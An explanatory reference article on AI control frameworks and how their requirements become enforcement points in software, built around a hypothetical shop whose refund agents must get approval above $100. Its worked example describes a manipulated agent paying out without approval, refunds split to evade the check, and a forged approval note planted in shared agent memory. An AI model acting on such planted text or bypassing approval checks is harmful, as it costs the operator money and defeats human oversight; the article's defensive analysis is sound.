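# Published control frameworks for AI systems: what they cover and how they become engineering practice

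## What a control framework is, and what it means for one to be complete

A control framework for artificial intelligence (AI) is a published, organised collection of controls, control objectives or required outcomes that organisations use to keep their AI systems secure, lawful and under human oversight. Government agencies, international standards bodies and industry groups write these frameworks. A company may adopt one because a law or a large customer demands it, or because starting from an existing list is easier than starting from nothing.

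The basic unit of a control framework is the control, a measure that changes a risk, such as a rule, a technical restriction, a review or a record. *Information technology* (2023), an standard from two international standards bodies better known as ISO/IEC 42001, defines a control slightly more broadly, as any "measure that maintains and/or modifies risk". The standard also notes that controls may not always have the effect their owners intend or assume. A measure can therefore count as a control and change nothing, so counting controls is a poor way to measure safety.

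A control objective states what a control must achieve, but not how. For example, "No large refund goes out without a person's consent" is an objective. One control that could meet it is a program that holds the payment until a manager clicks a button. Another is giving only the manager the password to the payment account. A risk catalogue lists things that can go wrong, with or without controls for them.

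### The refund system

An online shop might run its customer service on AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions through tools in pursuit of a goal. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026) described an agent system as at least one generative AI model plus "scaffolding software" that gives the model tools.

The shop has three agents. An orchestrator reads the customer's message and directs two sub-agents. The records agent can look up orders and customer records. The refund agent can send money back through a payment tool. All three can read and add to a shared memory of notes. The shop's only rule about money is that refunds above $100 to one customer need human approval.

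The orchestration software is the program around the agents that routes tasks, passes messages, calls tools, and keeps state and permissions. It is ordinary code, so a comparison with 100 gives the same result however the customer phrases the complaint, whereas the orchestrator is an agent with a model inside it, and a cleverly worded message can change what it does. Koch and Wellbrock (2026), in *Beyond Task Success*, place live control of agents in the orchestration software because tool permissions, approvals and logs all pass through it. They add that it can enforce only the requirements that software can judge from the information it has at the moment of action. An enforcement point is a place where software can allow, change, refuse or hold an action for approval before it takes effect. In the shop, the obvious enforcement point is just before the call to the payment tool.

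This reference uses the term AI, but recent US sources may use "Super Intelligence" (SI) instead. An executive order of 29 September 2026, announced in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in federal usage. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that the order defines SI by the existing legal definition of AI. The shop's refund agent therefore counts as SI, however modest its abilities. NIST has renamed a current project to match but left its older documents unchanged, so both terms are now in use with the same meaning.

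### Four kinds of document

People use the word "framework" for at least four kinds of document, and "we follow a framework" means something different for each.

Some frameworks describe a management process, including who in the organisation is responsible for AI, how staff assess risks and choose measures, and when they reassess. If the shop follows such a framework, it will have a named owner for the refund system and a date for the next risk assessment, but the framework won't supply the figure of $100 or any code.

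A control catalogue lists the measures themselves. The best-known general one is NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), usually called SP 800-53. It predates agents, but NIST still updates it. According to NIST, an organisation first forms a general plan for its risks and then goes to the catalogue for particular tools. NIST calls the catalogue a "toolbox" and deliberately keeps the controls independent of the process for selecting them, so the catalogue alone doesn't tell an organisation which controls it needs. Many entries also contain blanks for values that the organisation must supply itself, such as the shop's $100.

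A risk list names hazards, such as "an outsider plants false information in an agent's memory". For the shop, that entry would be useful because it draws the builder's attention to the shared notes, but reading it doesn't make the system any less exposed. Some lists include countermeasures for each hazard, while others only describe the hazards.

A certification standard words its requirements so that an outsider can decide whether an organisation has met them. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Security techniques — Information security management systems — Overview and vocabulary* (2018) uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. It defines an audit as a systematic and independent comparison of evidence with set criteria. An auditor can therefore fault an organisation for missing a "shall", but not for ignoring a "should" or overlooking a danger that the criteria leave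 out.

Real documents mix these kinds of text. The main clauses of ISO/IEC 42001 set out a management process, one annex contains a short control catalogue, and another lists risk sources. Its requirements use "shall" so that auditors can certify organizations against them. It therefore makes more sense to classify individual pages than whole documents.

### Three meanings of "complete"

On its opening page NIST puts three questions to any organisation that uses the SP 800-53 catalogue. Which controls does it need? Has it implemented them, or does it have a plan to? How confident must it be that the controls, as designed and implemented, are effective? Each question goes with a different sense in which a control set can be complete:

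- **On paper:** the set addresses every important risk.
- **In software:** every requirement has a working counterpart in the program that runs the agents.
- **In effect:** the working controls reduce the risks.

A vendor who advertises "full coverage" has usually established something about the paper. The refund system shows how little follows from that.

Suppose the shop's control set contains the line "a person approves high-value refunds". A reviewer can then mark the risk that an agent wrongly pays out large sums as covered. The builder implements the line by adding a sentence to the refund agent's instructions, telling it to ask for approval above $100. The set is complete on paper, but nothing in the code can stop a payment. When a customer writes a long, plausible message about a ruined wedding and a promise from head office, the model calls the payment tool for $400, and the money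 is paid without anyone's approval.

Koch and Wellbrock found this mismatch across the literature and call it the "governance-to-action closure gap". They argue that governance documents define what must hold but do not identify which points in the running system can block an action, rewrite it, send it for approval or later prove what happened. They hand-coded twenty-four sources (fifteen research papers and nine official documents or summaries), which they chose for relevance and do not present as exhaustive. For the ISO standards, they worked mainly from public scope pages and summaries because the full texts are not free. This weakens their low rating of those standards on live control, because ISO/IEC 42001 alone has an annex of some 25 pages on how to implement its controls.

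The general point still holds, partly because NIST deliberately left open who or what satisfies a control. When it revised SP 800-53, NIST removed the responsible party from each control statement, so the text no longer assigns the job to "the information system" or "the organization". Either a clerk with a procedure manual or a program can satisfy such a control. This makes the catalogue usable by many kinds of reader, but leaves them all the work of turning the controls into software. A plan also counts as an answer to NIST's second question, so a ticket in next quarter's backlog could be enough.

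Some requirements, such as staff training, should have no counterpart in software. Koch and Wellbrock give fairness as another example, since whether a decision was fair usually depends on contested judgement, which a yes-or-no check cannot replace. A control set should not be penalised for lacking software checks for these, so its completeness in software should be judged only against the requirements that software can implement, and someone has to decide which those are.

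In a better implementation, the orchestration software checks the amount before each call to the payment tool and holds anything over $100 until a manager approves it. A tester tries a $150 refund and the software holds it, so the requirement now has a working check. The next afternoon, one customer obtains three $60 refunds for the same order. The refunds total $180, but none went to a manager, because the software checks each payment separately and the requirement applies to refunds per customer.

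The same loss can happen in other ways. A customer might write that a manager has already agreed. The records agent copies this into the shared memory, and the refund agent passes it along as proof of approval. If the code checks only that some approval is present, it will accept the false one. Even if the check is sound, a manager with forty requests an hour to clear might approve them all.

Koch and Wellbrock work through a close relative of this case, a purchasing agent that must get human approval above a spending threshold. They describe three ways for it to go wrong:

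- The agent uses an out-of-date supplier record and sends a valid-looking order to a company that nobody approved, because the check on suppliers was not tied to the moment of sending.
- The agent does pause for approval, but the log omits who gave it and what the approver saw. The purchase may be perfectly proper. Nobody can show that it was.
- A blunt rule blocks every supplier outside the catalogue, including one the company needs in an emergency.

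These constructed cases show that the failures are possible, but not how common they are. When discussing gaps, it is also easy to forget that closing them can have downsides. The shop could end the $60 trick by holding every refund for a manager, but people would then wait days for $5.

NIST counts a control as effective to the extent that it is correctly in place, operates as intended and produces the desired outcome "with respect to meeting the designated security and privacy requirements". Effectiveness therefore depends on how the requirement is written. If someone at the shop had written it per payment, the check that let $180 through would be fully effective by this measure. To learn whether the check reduces the risk, the shop has to compare how much money leaves wrongly with it and without it. The announcement of NIST's *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems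 and Organizations* (2021), the draft of its guide for assessors, rejects the idea that assessments are about checklists or simple pass/fail results. NIST presents the final guide as a way to verify that controls exist, meet their objectives and achieve the outcomes people wanted from them, but those outcomes are hard to assess if nobody wrote them down.

The three meanings also do not build on one another. Suppose the shop's payment provider caps refunds at $500 a day for reasons of its own. The cap limits the damage from every failure above, but it isn't in the shop's control set. A review of the written control set would therefore report a gap even though the remaining risk is fairly small.

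### Complete relative to what

Nobody can list everything that might go wrong, so any claim of completeness depends on a particular list of risks, whether or not anyone states it. ISO/IEC call their annex of controls "not exhaustive". An organisation works out the controls it needs from its own risk assessment, then compares them with the annex to see whether it has left out something necessary. This procedure is good at catching forgotten controls, but it catches a forgotten risk only if a control in the annex happens to bring it to mind. If nobody at the shop has thought about false notes in the shared memory, the shop's documents can be in perfect order and contain nothing about them. For the same reason, coverage, the share of a stated list that a control set addresses, has no meaning until someone produces the list.

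Scope narrows the claim further. The project that NIST renamed in October, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, will adapt the SP 800-53 controls to AI, with a focus on the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. A control set could be complete for that purpose and still not address a refund agent that turns down customers from poorer districts more often than others. NIST also proposes separate use cases for single agents and for several agents together. This makes sense because a list written for one agent has little reason to mention messages between an orchestrator and a sub-agent, or a memory that three agents write to, and much of the trouble above began in those parts of the shop's system. An organisation also sets a scope when it decides which departments and systems its management process covers. If the shop's certificate covered only its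 warehouse software, it would be genuine but would have no bearing on refunds.

Then there is the question of whose completeness it is. ISO/IEC note that an organisation's role can determine which requirements and controls apply to it, and how far. At least three roles matter for the refund system, and one company may hold more than one of them:

| Role | What it can do about wrongful refunds | What it cannot do |
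|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Train the model to resist planted instructions; publish test results | Hold a payment in the shop's system |
| Application builder | Put a check before the payment tool; record each approval | Decide how much money the shop will risk |
| Deployer (the shop) | Set the threshold; name an approver and give that person time to look | Retrain the model |

A control set for model developers can omit refund approval without leaving a gap, because the developer has nowhere to implement it, but the same omission in the builder's set would be serious. Problems tend to arise where one party's responsibilities meet another's. For example, the builder might ship the approval check with a threshold that is blank by default and documentation that makes the customer responsible for setting it. The customer, a shop, might leave it blank, assuming that a product sold with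 "human approval" has it switched on. The developer might have done everything on its own list. A $4,000 refund could then go out without anyone's approval, even though each of the three can show a control set that is complete for its role.

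## Frameworks for organisations: the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU AI Act

Three documents come up in almost every discussion of how an organisation should govern its AI: the voluntary NIST AI Risk Management Framework, the management standard ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU AI Act. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) compares them and finds that they differ in subject as well as in legal force. The NIST framework covers managing risk over a system's life, the ISO/IEC standard covers an organisation and its procedures, and the Act covers particular AI systems and the companies that sell or use them. The shop with the refund agents could therefore do well under one while another hardly applied to it.

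### The NIST framework

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (AI RMF), released in January 2023, is voluntary guidance for any organisation that designs, develops, uses or evaluates AI. Its core has four functions called Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Under Govern, the shop would decide who is accountable for the refund system and how much loss it will tolerate. Under Map, it would write down what the agents are for, whom they affect and what could go wrong. Under Measure, it would test the system. Under Manage, it would decide which of the measured risks to treat, and treat them. The shop would repeat these functions, since a new model or payment tool changes the answers.

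The functions contain 19 categories and 72 subcategories. Each subcategory states an outcome the organisation should achieve, so it resembles a control objective more than a control. Under Manage 2.4, for example, the organisation has ways to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" a system that isn't performing as intended, and people know whose job that is. The shop could meet this with a switch that cuts the refund agent off from the payment tool, or with an engineer's phone number. NIST's Playbook of suggested actions is also voluntary.

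In July 2024 NIST added a profile for generative AI, a companion document that applies the framework to that technology. According to Dhiman, the profile lists twelve risk areas that are particular to generative AI or that generative AI makes worse, and proposes more than two hundred actions, each tied to one of the four functions. Although the profile is mostly not about agents, two of the risk areas matter a good deal for the shop. "Human-AI configuration" includes people trusting a system too much, like the manager who approves forty requests an hour. "Information security" includes instructions that an attacker hides in text the model will read, which is one of the main dangers to the refund system.

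Voluntary guidance can gain legal weight when a law refers to it. Colorado's first AI law recognised the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 as a basis for a legal defence, but Dhiman notes that the state repealed and replaced that law in 2026.

NIST is revising the framework. According to a notice above the online text of *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), at least part of the revision stems from the AI Action Plan of July 2025, in which the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. None of those changes concerns agents. In a March 2026 briefing, NIST (2026) listed the revised framework as future work and guidelines on agent security as a separate item. The revised framework had not appeared by the start of December, so version 1.0 remains the current version.

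### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, suits a company that needs to show customers a certificate, because there is no certification for the AI RMF. It applies to organisations that develop, provide or use AI. Its requirements, in clauses 4 to 10, follow the same layout as ISO's standards for quality and information security, so a company that already follows one of those standards can extend its existing reviews and paperwork to AI.

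The clauses run roughly in the order in which a company would do the work:

- **Clauses 4 and 5** cover scope and leadership. The shop decides which departments and AI systems are in, adopts a policy and assigns responsibilities.
- **Clause 6** covers planning, including the assessment of risks and impacts and the choice of controls.
- **Clauses 7 and 8** cover resources, skills, documents and day-to-day operation.
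- **Clauses 9 and 10** cover checking the results, through monitoring, internal audits and management reviews, and correcting what went wrong.

Clause 6 calls for a risk assessment, which covers what could stop the organisation from meeting its objectives for AI, and an impact assessment, which covers consequences for individuals, groups and society. If the refund agent turns down customers from poorer districts more often than others, the shop may save money, so a risk assessment that looks only at the shop's losses could miss the problem. An impact assessment should catch it if someone compares refusal rates across districts.

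Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001 lists 38 controls under nine objectives. They cover AI policies, internal organisation, resources, impact assessment, the system life cycle, data, information for outsiders, responsible use, and relations with suppliers and customers. Most controls are one sentence long, and Annex B gives guidance on each.

An organisation doesn't have to adopt all 38 controls, but it must write a Statement of Applicability, which lists the controls it considers necessary and justifies each inclusion and exclusion. The shop, which rents its model from a developer, could reasonably exclude a control on preparing training data because it trains nothing. Excluding the control on event logs would be harder to justify, since the shop's risk assessment presumably covers disputed refunds. Outsiders can use the statement to see which controls an organisation left out and challenge its reasons.

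But it does this only for controls already listed. If the shop's risk assessment misses the false approval in the shared memory, the statement can account for all 38 controls without anyone having to justify the gap.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act is a binding law that also applies to companies outside the EU if they place AI systems on the EU market. It bans some practices, imposes heavy duties for "high-risk" systems, requires disclosure of the use of AI for some others, and leaves most of the rest unregulated. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product listed in Annex I, such as a machine or a medical device, or because its intended purpose is listed in Annex III, which includes uses in hiring, education, border control, and assessing a person's creditworthiness. Most high-risk duties fall on the provider, which develops the system or has it developed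 and markets it under its own name, while the deployer, which uses the system, has fewer duties.

The provider's main duties for a high-risk system are these:

| Article | Duty |
|---|---|
| 9 | Run a risk management process throughout the system's life, covering known and reasonably foreseeable risks, including foreseeable misuse |
| 10 | Govern the quality and suitability of training, validation and test data |
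| 11 and 12 | Keep technical documentation; build the system so that it logs events automatically |
| 13 | Give deployers instructions that let them understand and properly use the system |
| 14 | Design the system so that people can oversee it |
| 15 | Achieve suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity |
| 72 | Collect and analyse data on how the system performs after it goes on the market |

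Articles 9 and 72 require builders of high-risk systems to use what they learn after release in their risk management. If the refund system were high-risk, its builder would have to test the $100 check before release, gather data from use, notice that customers were splitting refunds into $60 pieces, and take this into account in its risk management.

These duties do not yet apply. The original date for the Annex III systems was 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved it. Negotiators agreed on the text in May, Parliament and the Council adopted it in June, and the final act bears the date of 8 July. It entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, six days before the old deadline. The current timetable, from European Parliament Research's *AI Act*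 (2025), a briefing with an update of October 2026, is:

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions and the original bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, and enforcement of the rules in application |
| 2 December 2026 | The bans that the Omnibus added, on AI systems that make non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
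| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems on the Annex III list |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products |

The delay happened mainly because the technical standards weren't ready. The Act's duties are broad, and harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, were meant to give them technical content. Once the EU's Official Journal has published a standard's reference, a provider that follows the standard has a presumption of conformity, which means authorities presume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A provider can comply without following a standard, but it must then show by other means that, for example, its oversight arrangements are good enough.

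The Commission asked two of these bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for standards on high-risk systems in May 2023. They missed the April 2025 deadline and a second one in August 2025, according to European Parliament Research. The first standard completed was EN 18286:2026, on quality management, which was released in the summer of 2026, according to *ISO 42001 jetzt auf Deutsch* on the German privacy site Dr. Datenschutz. The standard gives a presumption of conformity only once its reference is published in the Official Journal. The Commission announced that publication on 19 October, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*.

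The one published standard helps, but it covers quality management, which is a separate duty under Article 17. In October the other standards for high-risk systems were still in development. A builder who wants to know what the EU considers adequate human oversight under Article 14 therefore has no harmonised standard to consult, a year before the first high-risk duties apply. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is not a substitute, because it carries no presumption of conformity with the Act.

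Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act asks too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus gave more time without fixing this, calling the changes "more cosmetic than real". That seems fair for the core high-risk duties, which survive largely intact, but less fair elsewhere. For example, the Omnibus narrowed the meaning of "safety component" to exclude AI that only adds convenience or efficiency to a product. A different concern is that if standards bodies decide what "effective" oversight means in practice, much of the law's real content comes from their committees. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced a request to the Commission for more openness in that process.

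### Human oversight in all three

Human oversight is a good test of how much these texts specify, because all three cover it and the shop's one rule about money depends on it.

Subcategory Map 3.5 of the AI RMF calls for processes for human oversight to be "defined, assessed, and documented" in line with the organisation's own policies. ISO/IEC 42001 covers oversight mainly under a control on use, which requires an organisation to "define and document the processes for the responsible use of AI systems". The guidance in Annex B lists human reviewers with the authority to override the system as one way to do this.

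Article 14 of the AI Act goes further by requiring that high-risk systems can be "effectively overseen by natural persons" while in use. The provider must enable the overseer to understand the system's limits, stay alert to the tendency to over-trust it, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Article 26 adds that the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For remote biometric identification, with some exceptions, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

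Unsurprisingly, none of the three texts gives the builder of the refund system the $100 limit for the approval check. They also don't specify whether the limit applies per payment or per customer, what the manager must see before deciding, how many requests one manager can reasonably handle, what happens to a request that nobody answers, or how the software should tell a manager's approval from a note claiming that a manager approved. Whether the check worked in the shop depended on these decisions.

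The wording makes some difference. The weakest version of the shop's control was a sentence in the refund agent's instructions telling it to ask for approval. The shop could define and document that process and reasonably claim to meet the NIST outcome and the ISO/IEC control, although an assessor who read "assessed" strictly would want to see a test. The instruction would probably not satisfy Article 14, because it gives nobody the power to stop a payment. "Effectively" is vague, but an authority could cite it against a control that is only a request to the model.

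*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) argues that the frameworks' vagueness is their central fault. It points out that an organisation can follow the AI RMF completely and still not know whether its system is safe enough for a hospital, because the framework contains no thresholds or decision rules. ISO certification, it argues, shows that a company followed the right procedures, not that a given system should run in a given place. The paper is largely right, but it overstates the case against the AI Act, which does settle that question for the practices it bans.

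Saparning's remedy is to score a system from 0 to 100 on each of five dimensions (risk, alignment, effects on third parties, control and auditability) and permit it to operate only if its lowest score reaches a threshold. The advantage is that a system without an off-switch can't pass on a good average. But each jurisdiction would set the thresholds for each field of use, which leaves the hard decision to a regulator. He also defines the risk dimension as the probability and severity of harm, so unless someone reverses that scale, a more dangerous system would pass more easily.

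### Is generality a fault?

There is a good case for leaving so much open. A hospital scanner, a hiring tool and a refund agent all need human oversight, but hardly any specific rule would suit all three. Specific rules also go out of date. If NIST had required in January 2023 that a person read each answer before a chatbot shows it, the rule would be of little use to a company whose agents call payment tools. Map 3.5 applies to those agents as written, and NIST could add newer detail in the 2024 profile without revising the main text.

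However, new technology can make even general texts outdated. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act sorted systems by risk, partly using a list of intended purposes. Large language models have no single intended purpose, so Parliament and the Council added a chapter on general-purpose models before the law passed.

The Omnibus takes a middle way in its new ban on "nudification" tools, which includes systems that foreseeably produce such images and lack "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. That wording is as general as anything in Article 14, but a recital, part of the explanatory text before the articles, gives examples of safeguards, including data cleaning, refusal training, filters, and guardrails that act on prompts while the system runs. To count as adequate, measures should match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood.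 Builders can act on this guidance, and legislators could in principle write a similar passage about agents and approval checks.

Dhiman sees a "widening gap" between all three instruments and agentic AI, and a common criticism is that the texts don't address agents at all. It is mostly true that they don't use the term, although ISO/IEC 42001 takes its terms from an earlier standard, ISO/IEC 22989, which does define an AI agent. But a duty can apply to agents without naming them, so the useful test is to take an agent system and see which duties apply.

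The AI Act places very few obligations on the refund system in an EU shop. The system must let customers know that they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. The shop must also take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI, whereas before the Omnibus it had to ensure that understanding. Articles 9 to 15 don't apply because refunds aren't on the Annex III list. The same would be true if a plain statistical model approved the refunds instead of an agent.

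Suppose instead that a lender uses the same three-agent design to decide who gets a loan. Creditworthiness is on the list, so from December 2027 the high-risk duties will apply, and several of them fit agents rather well:

- The Act's definition of an AI system expressly allows for "varying levels of autonomy", and under Article 14 the oversight must be in proportion to that autonomy, among other things. An agent that sends out decisions by itself needs more oversight than one that drafts them.
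- Article 9 covers reasonably foreseeable risks. False notes in a shared memory are foreseeable by now, whatever the Act calls them.
- Article 15 requires resilience against outsiders who try to alter a system's behaviour by exploiting its weaknesses. An applicant who hides instructions in an uploaded payslip is doing just that.
- Under Article 12 the system must log events automatically, which would include at least some of what the agents do.

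The lender therefore does have duties, but it lacks help in carrying them out. Article 14 gives the overseer the power to disregard or reverse an "output". This works for a recommendation on a screen, but reversal may come too late once an agent has sent a rejection letter or moved money. On a sensible reading, the article requires a pause before such actions, because someone who can only watch provides little oversight, but this isn't explicit in the text. The article also doesn't specify whether the person should oversee the orchestrator, each sub-agent or every tool call, or what one agent may accept from another as proof of approval.

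The complaint applies more strongly to the two voluntary documents, because no authority or court can settle what they require when a builder finds too little detail in them. NIST seems to accept that agents need something more. In its request for information on agent security, which drew about 400 submissions, it asked, among other things, about possible gaps in existing cybersecurity approaches when organisations apply them to agents.

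### Frontier developers' own frameworks

Developers of the most capable models also face laws that require them to write and publish their own frameworks. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies this requirement to large frontier developers, meaning companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. New York's RAISE Act will impose a similar requirement from January 2027. These frameworks deal with catastrophes, not smaller harms such as a wrongful refund. The California law's threshold is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. Each developer also chooses its own thresholds for action, so two companies can both comply while acting at different levels of risk. Under the EU's comparable Code of Practice for general-purpose models, providers of models with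 systemic risk describe their measures in a Safety and Security Framework. DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that such a provider must assign four responsibilities (risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance) and describe the allocation in that document. SB 53 is more specific than the three general instruments on one aspect of human oversight, because a developer's framework must cover the risk that a model used inside the company gets around the mechanisms meant to oversee it.

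## Control catalogues and overlays: the AI Controls Matrix and NIST SP 800-53

Control catalogues are more detailed than the general frameworks, so a builder deciding what to put in front of the payment tool might look there next. The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), an industry non-profit, publishes a catalogue for AI systems that run in the cloud. NIST is adapting its existing SP 800-53 catalogue to AI, and is also annotating its general cybersecurity framework with advice on AI. All three projects reuse controls that security teams developed for ordinary software. This saves a lot of work, but unlike ordinary software, an AI system might pay out $400 because a customer wrote a moving message about a ruined wedding.

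### The AI Controls Matrix

CSA's AI Controls Matrix (AICM) is a spreadsheet with guidance attached. Version 1.1, from June 2026, has 247 control objectives, four more than the first version, in 18 domains (Bregkou 2026, *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*). The AICM contains everything in CSA's older Cloud Controls Matrix, so a company that already follows that catalogue can extend its work to AI.

The only wholly new domain, Model Security, has 13 controls against threats such as poisoned models and stolen model weights. Other domains also include AI controls, such as one on prompt injection (attacks that use hidden instructions) and one on rehearsing the response to AI incidents. Still, much of the catalogue covers matters that any cloud company faces, such as physical security, staff and encryption keys.

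For example, the full text of row IAM-05 in the spreadsheet is "Employ the least privilege principle when implementing information system access." Least privilege means that each person or program gets only the access its work requires. Five more fields classify the row, and the security company Tripwire describes most of their possible values in an account of the first version. The right-hand column below gives illustrative values for the refund system, not CSA's own entries.

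| Field | What it records | Least privilege in the refund system |
|---|---|---|
| Control type | Whether the control is specific to AI, applies to AI and cloud alike, or is for cloud only | AI and cloud alike, since the principle is much older than agents |
| Ownership | Which supplier or customer must act, alone or with others | Shared: the shop decides what the refund agent needs, and the builder sets its permissions |
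| Architectural relevance | The layers involved: physical, network, compute, storage, application or data | Mainly application (the payment tool) and data (customer records) |
| Lifecycle relevance | The stages involved, from preparation to retirement | Mainly from deployment onwards, when the agents have live permissions |
| Threat category | The threats that the control counters | Disclosure of sensitive data, if an agent can read records it doesn't need |

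The five fields let a builder filter the spreadsheet, for example by hiding controls that concern data centres or belong to the model developer. But none of them shows whether software can enforce a control, so the builder still has to separate the remaining controls that could become code from those that call for a policy or a training course.

Version 1.1 also includes guidance for auditors and a 320-question form that suppliers can use to assess themselves or customers can use to assess suppliers. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* presents this packaging as more consequential than the extra controls. That is probably right for the shop, because it can send the form to several builders and compare their answers. But a "yes" on least privilege might mean that the builder restricted its own employees' accounts and never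 considered the refund agent's, so it would be better to ask which tools each agent can call.

### Who is responsible for what

The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Controls Matrix* (2025) divides responsibility among five roles:

| Role | What it does | In the refund example |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Develops, trains and distributes models | The company that trained the agents' model |
| Orchestrated service provider | Supplies platforms and orchestration layers that integrate and govern models | Whoever supplies the software that runs the three agents |
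| Application provider | Builds applications for end users on top of models | The builder of the refund application |
| AI customer | Uses AI services or applications, and controls their risks in its own organisation | The shop |
| Cloud service provider | Supplies the underlying infrastructure | The company whose servers run the system |

The builder's role depends on how it built the system. If it assembled the agents on another company's platform, it is an application provider and the platform company is the orchestrated service provider. If it also wrote the orchestration software, it holds both roles. A company that built everything except the model and the servers would hold three roles.

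The choice matters because the Cloud Security Alliance publishes separate guidance for each role. Its *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Orchestrated Service Providers (OSP)* (2026) contains advice for all roles and advice specific to orchestration providers. The advice for all roles comes closer to the shop's rule about refunds than anything in the NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or the EU AI Act. Under separation of duties, it recommends that different identities handle "authorization, approval, and execution", and that several people approve high-risk actions such as transactions. So the refund agent should not both decide that a manager has approved a payment and send the money.

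Another row recommends that builders give each agent a unique identity so that they can attribute actions to the right component. In the shop, a log could then show that the records agent, not a manager, wrote the note about approval in the shared memory. This would make the later dispute much shorter, though it would not stop the payment.

The advice specific to orchestration providers is less useful here. For least privilege, it deals mainly with the people who run the platform, such as support staff who can see customer data and engineers who need temporary access during an incident. The row on privileged access, which covers powerful permissions that a company should grant only for a limited time, also has an odd gap. Two of its recommendations, to document agents' privileged access as one would a user's and to audit it, apply to application providers and customers but not to orchestration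 providers. A builder that saw itself only as an orchestration provider could reasonably skip them, although its software holds the agents' permissions. Such a builder should treat itself as both an orchestration provider and an application provider, and read the guides for both.

### How an overlay works

An overlay adapts an existing control catalogue to one kind of system or use. It usually starts from a baseline, a ready-made selection of controls from the catalogue. For SP 800-53, NIST publishes security baselines for systems in which a failure would have a low, moderate or high impact. The overlay can then add controls that the baseline lacks, remove ones that don't fit, reword others and set values that the catalogue leaves blank. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* explains that it reuses the catalogue because many organisations already apply these controls and have procedures for planning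 and assessing them.

In January, NIST (2026) set out its three-step method for AI in an annotated outline. NIST staff first match attacks on machine learning from NIST's taxonomy to controls in SP 800-53. They then identify which of those controls an organisation with the moderate baseline should already have. Finally, they tailor the controls to the use in question.

The outline includes a template for tailored controls. The following table fills in that template for AC-06, the catalogue's control on least privilege, as it might apply to the refund agent. The entry is an illustration, not NIST's text.

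| Part of the template | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|
| Control | AC-06, Least Privilege |
| In the moderate baseline? | Yes |
| Lifecycle phase | Continuous |
| Assumption | Each agent has its own account, and the payment tool checks which account is calling it |
| Change to the control's wording | Only the refund agent may call the payment tool. Its refunds to one customer may not exceed [amount] in [period] without a manager's approval |
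| Parameters | $100; 30 days |
| Discussion | Approval must come through the manager's own account. A note in the shared memory does not count |
| Relevant attack | Instructions hidden in text that the agents read |

With this entry in force, the customer who splits a refund into $60 pieces gets only the first automatically, because the second would bring the total to $120. The false note about a manager's approval also fails. The entry does not solve the problem of the manager who has forty requests an hour.

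Most of the benefit comes from the changed wording. The catalogue's plain least-privilege principle only determines which agents can reach the payment tool, and the refund agent needs that access to do its job. The builder also needs a limit on what the agent may do with that access.

### What NIST has released

NIST has not published an entry like this for agents. It updated its project page on 20 October 2026, when it renamed the project from COSAiS to COSIS. The page lists two documents: a concept paper from August 2025 that proposes the use cases, and the January outline, which covers predictive AI (systems that use past data to forecast or classify). The page still lists the single-agent and multi-agent overlays as proposed use cases.

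The outline gives a fair idea of how much tailoring to expect. It works through eleven controls and names nearly fifty more for possible inclusion. Six of the eleven are not in the moderate baseline, so the overlay would add them. All eleven get new explanatory text, but none gets a changed requirement and only one gets a parameter, which covers how often to scan for vulnerabilities. NIST proposes scanning at deployment, after significant changes to the model or data pipeline, and at "organization-defined intervals", so each organization would still have to choose those intervals.

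The outline's entry on least privilege extends the principle to "non-human identities" such as services and AI agents, and suggests separate identities for training pipelines, inference services and monitoring agents. This would help a builder set up accounts, but the outline does not cover payment tools or what one agent may accept from another, because its two use cases are predicting equipment failures and screening job applicants.

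NIST also assumes that an organisation using the overlays already has a risk management process, a cybersecurity programme and the whole moderate baseline in place. A federal agency may well have all of these, but a small online shop probably doesn't. An overlay entry on the shop's refund agent would be of limited use if staff shared the password to the payment account. Use of the overlays is voluntary, and NIST asked reviewers to suggest alternatives to the baseline assumption.

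The schedule has slipped. NIST aimed to issue the first draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. The January outline moved the target to the third quarter, which ended in June 2026, and the October project page still doesn't list the draft. The agent overlay is the last of five planned reports. NIST intended to finish the series in 2027, "pending available resources".

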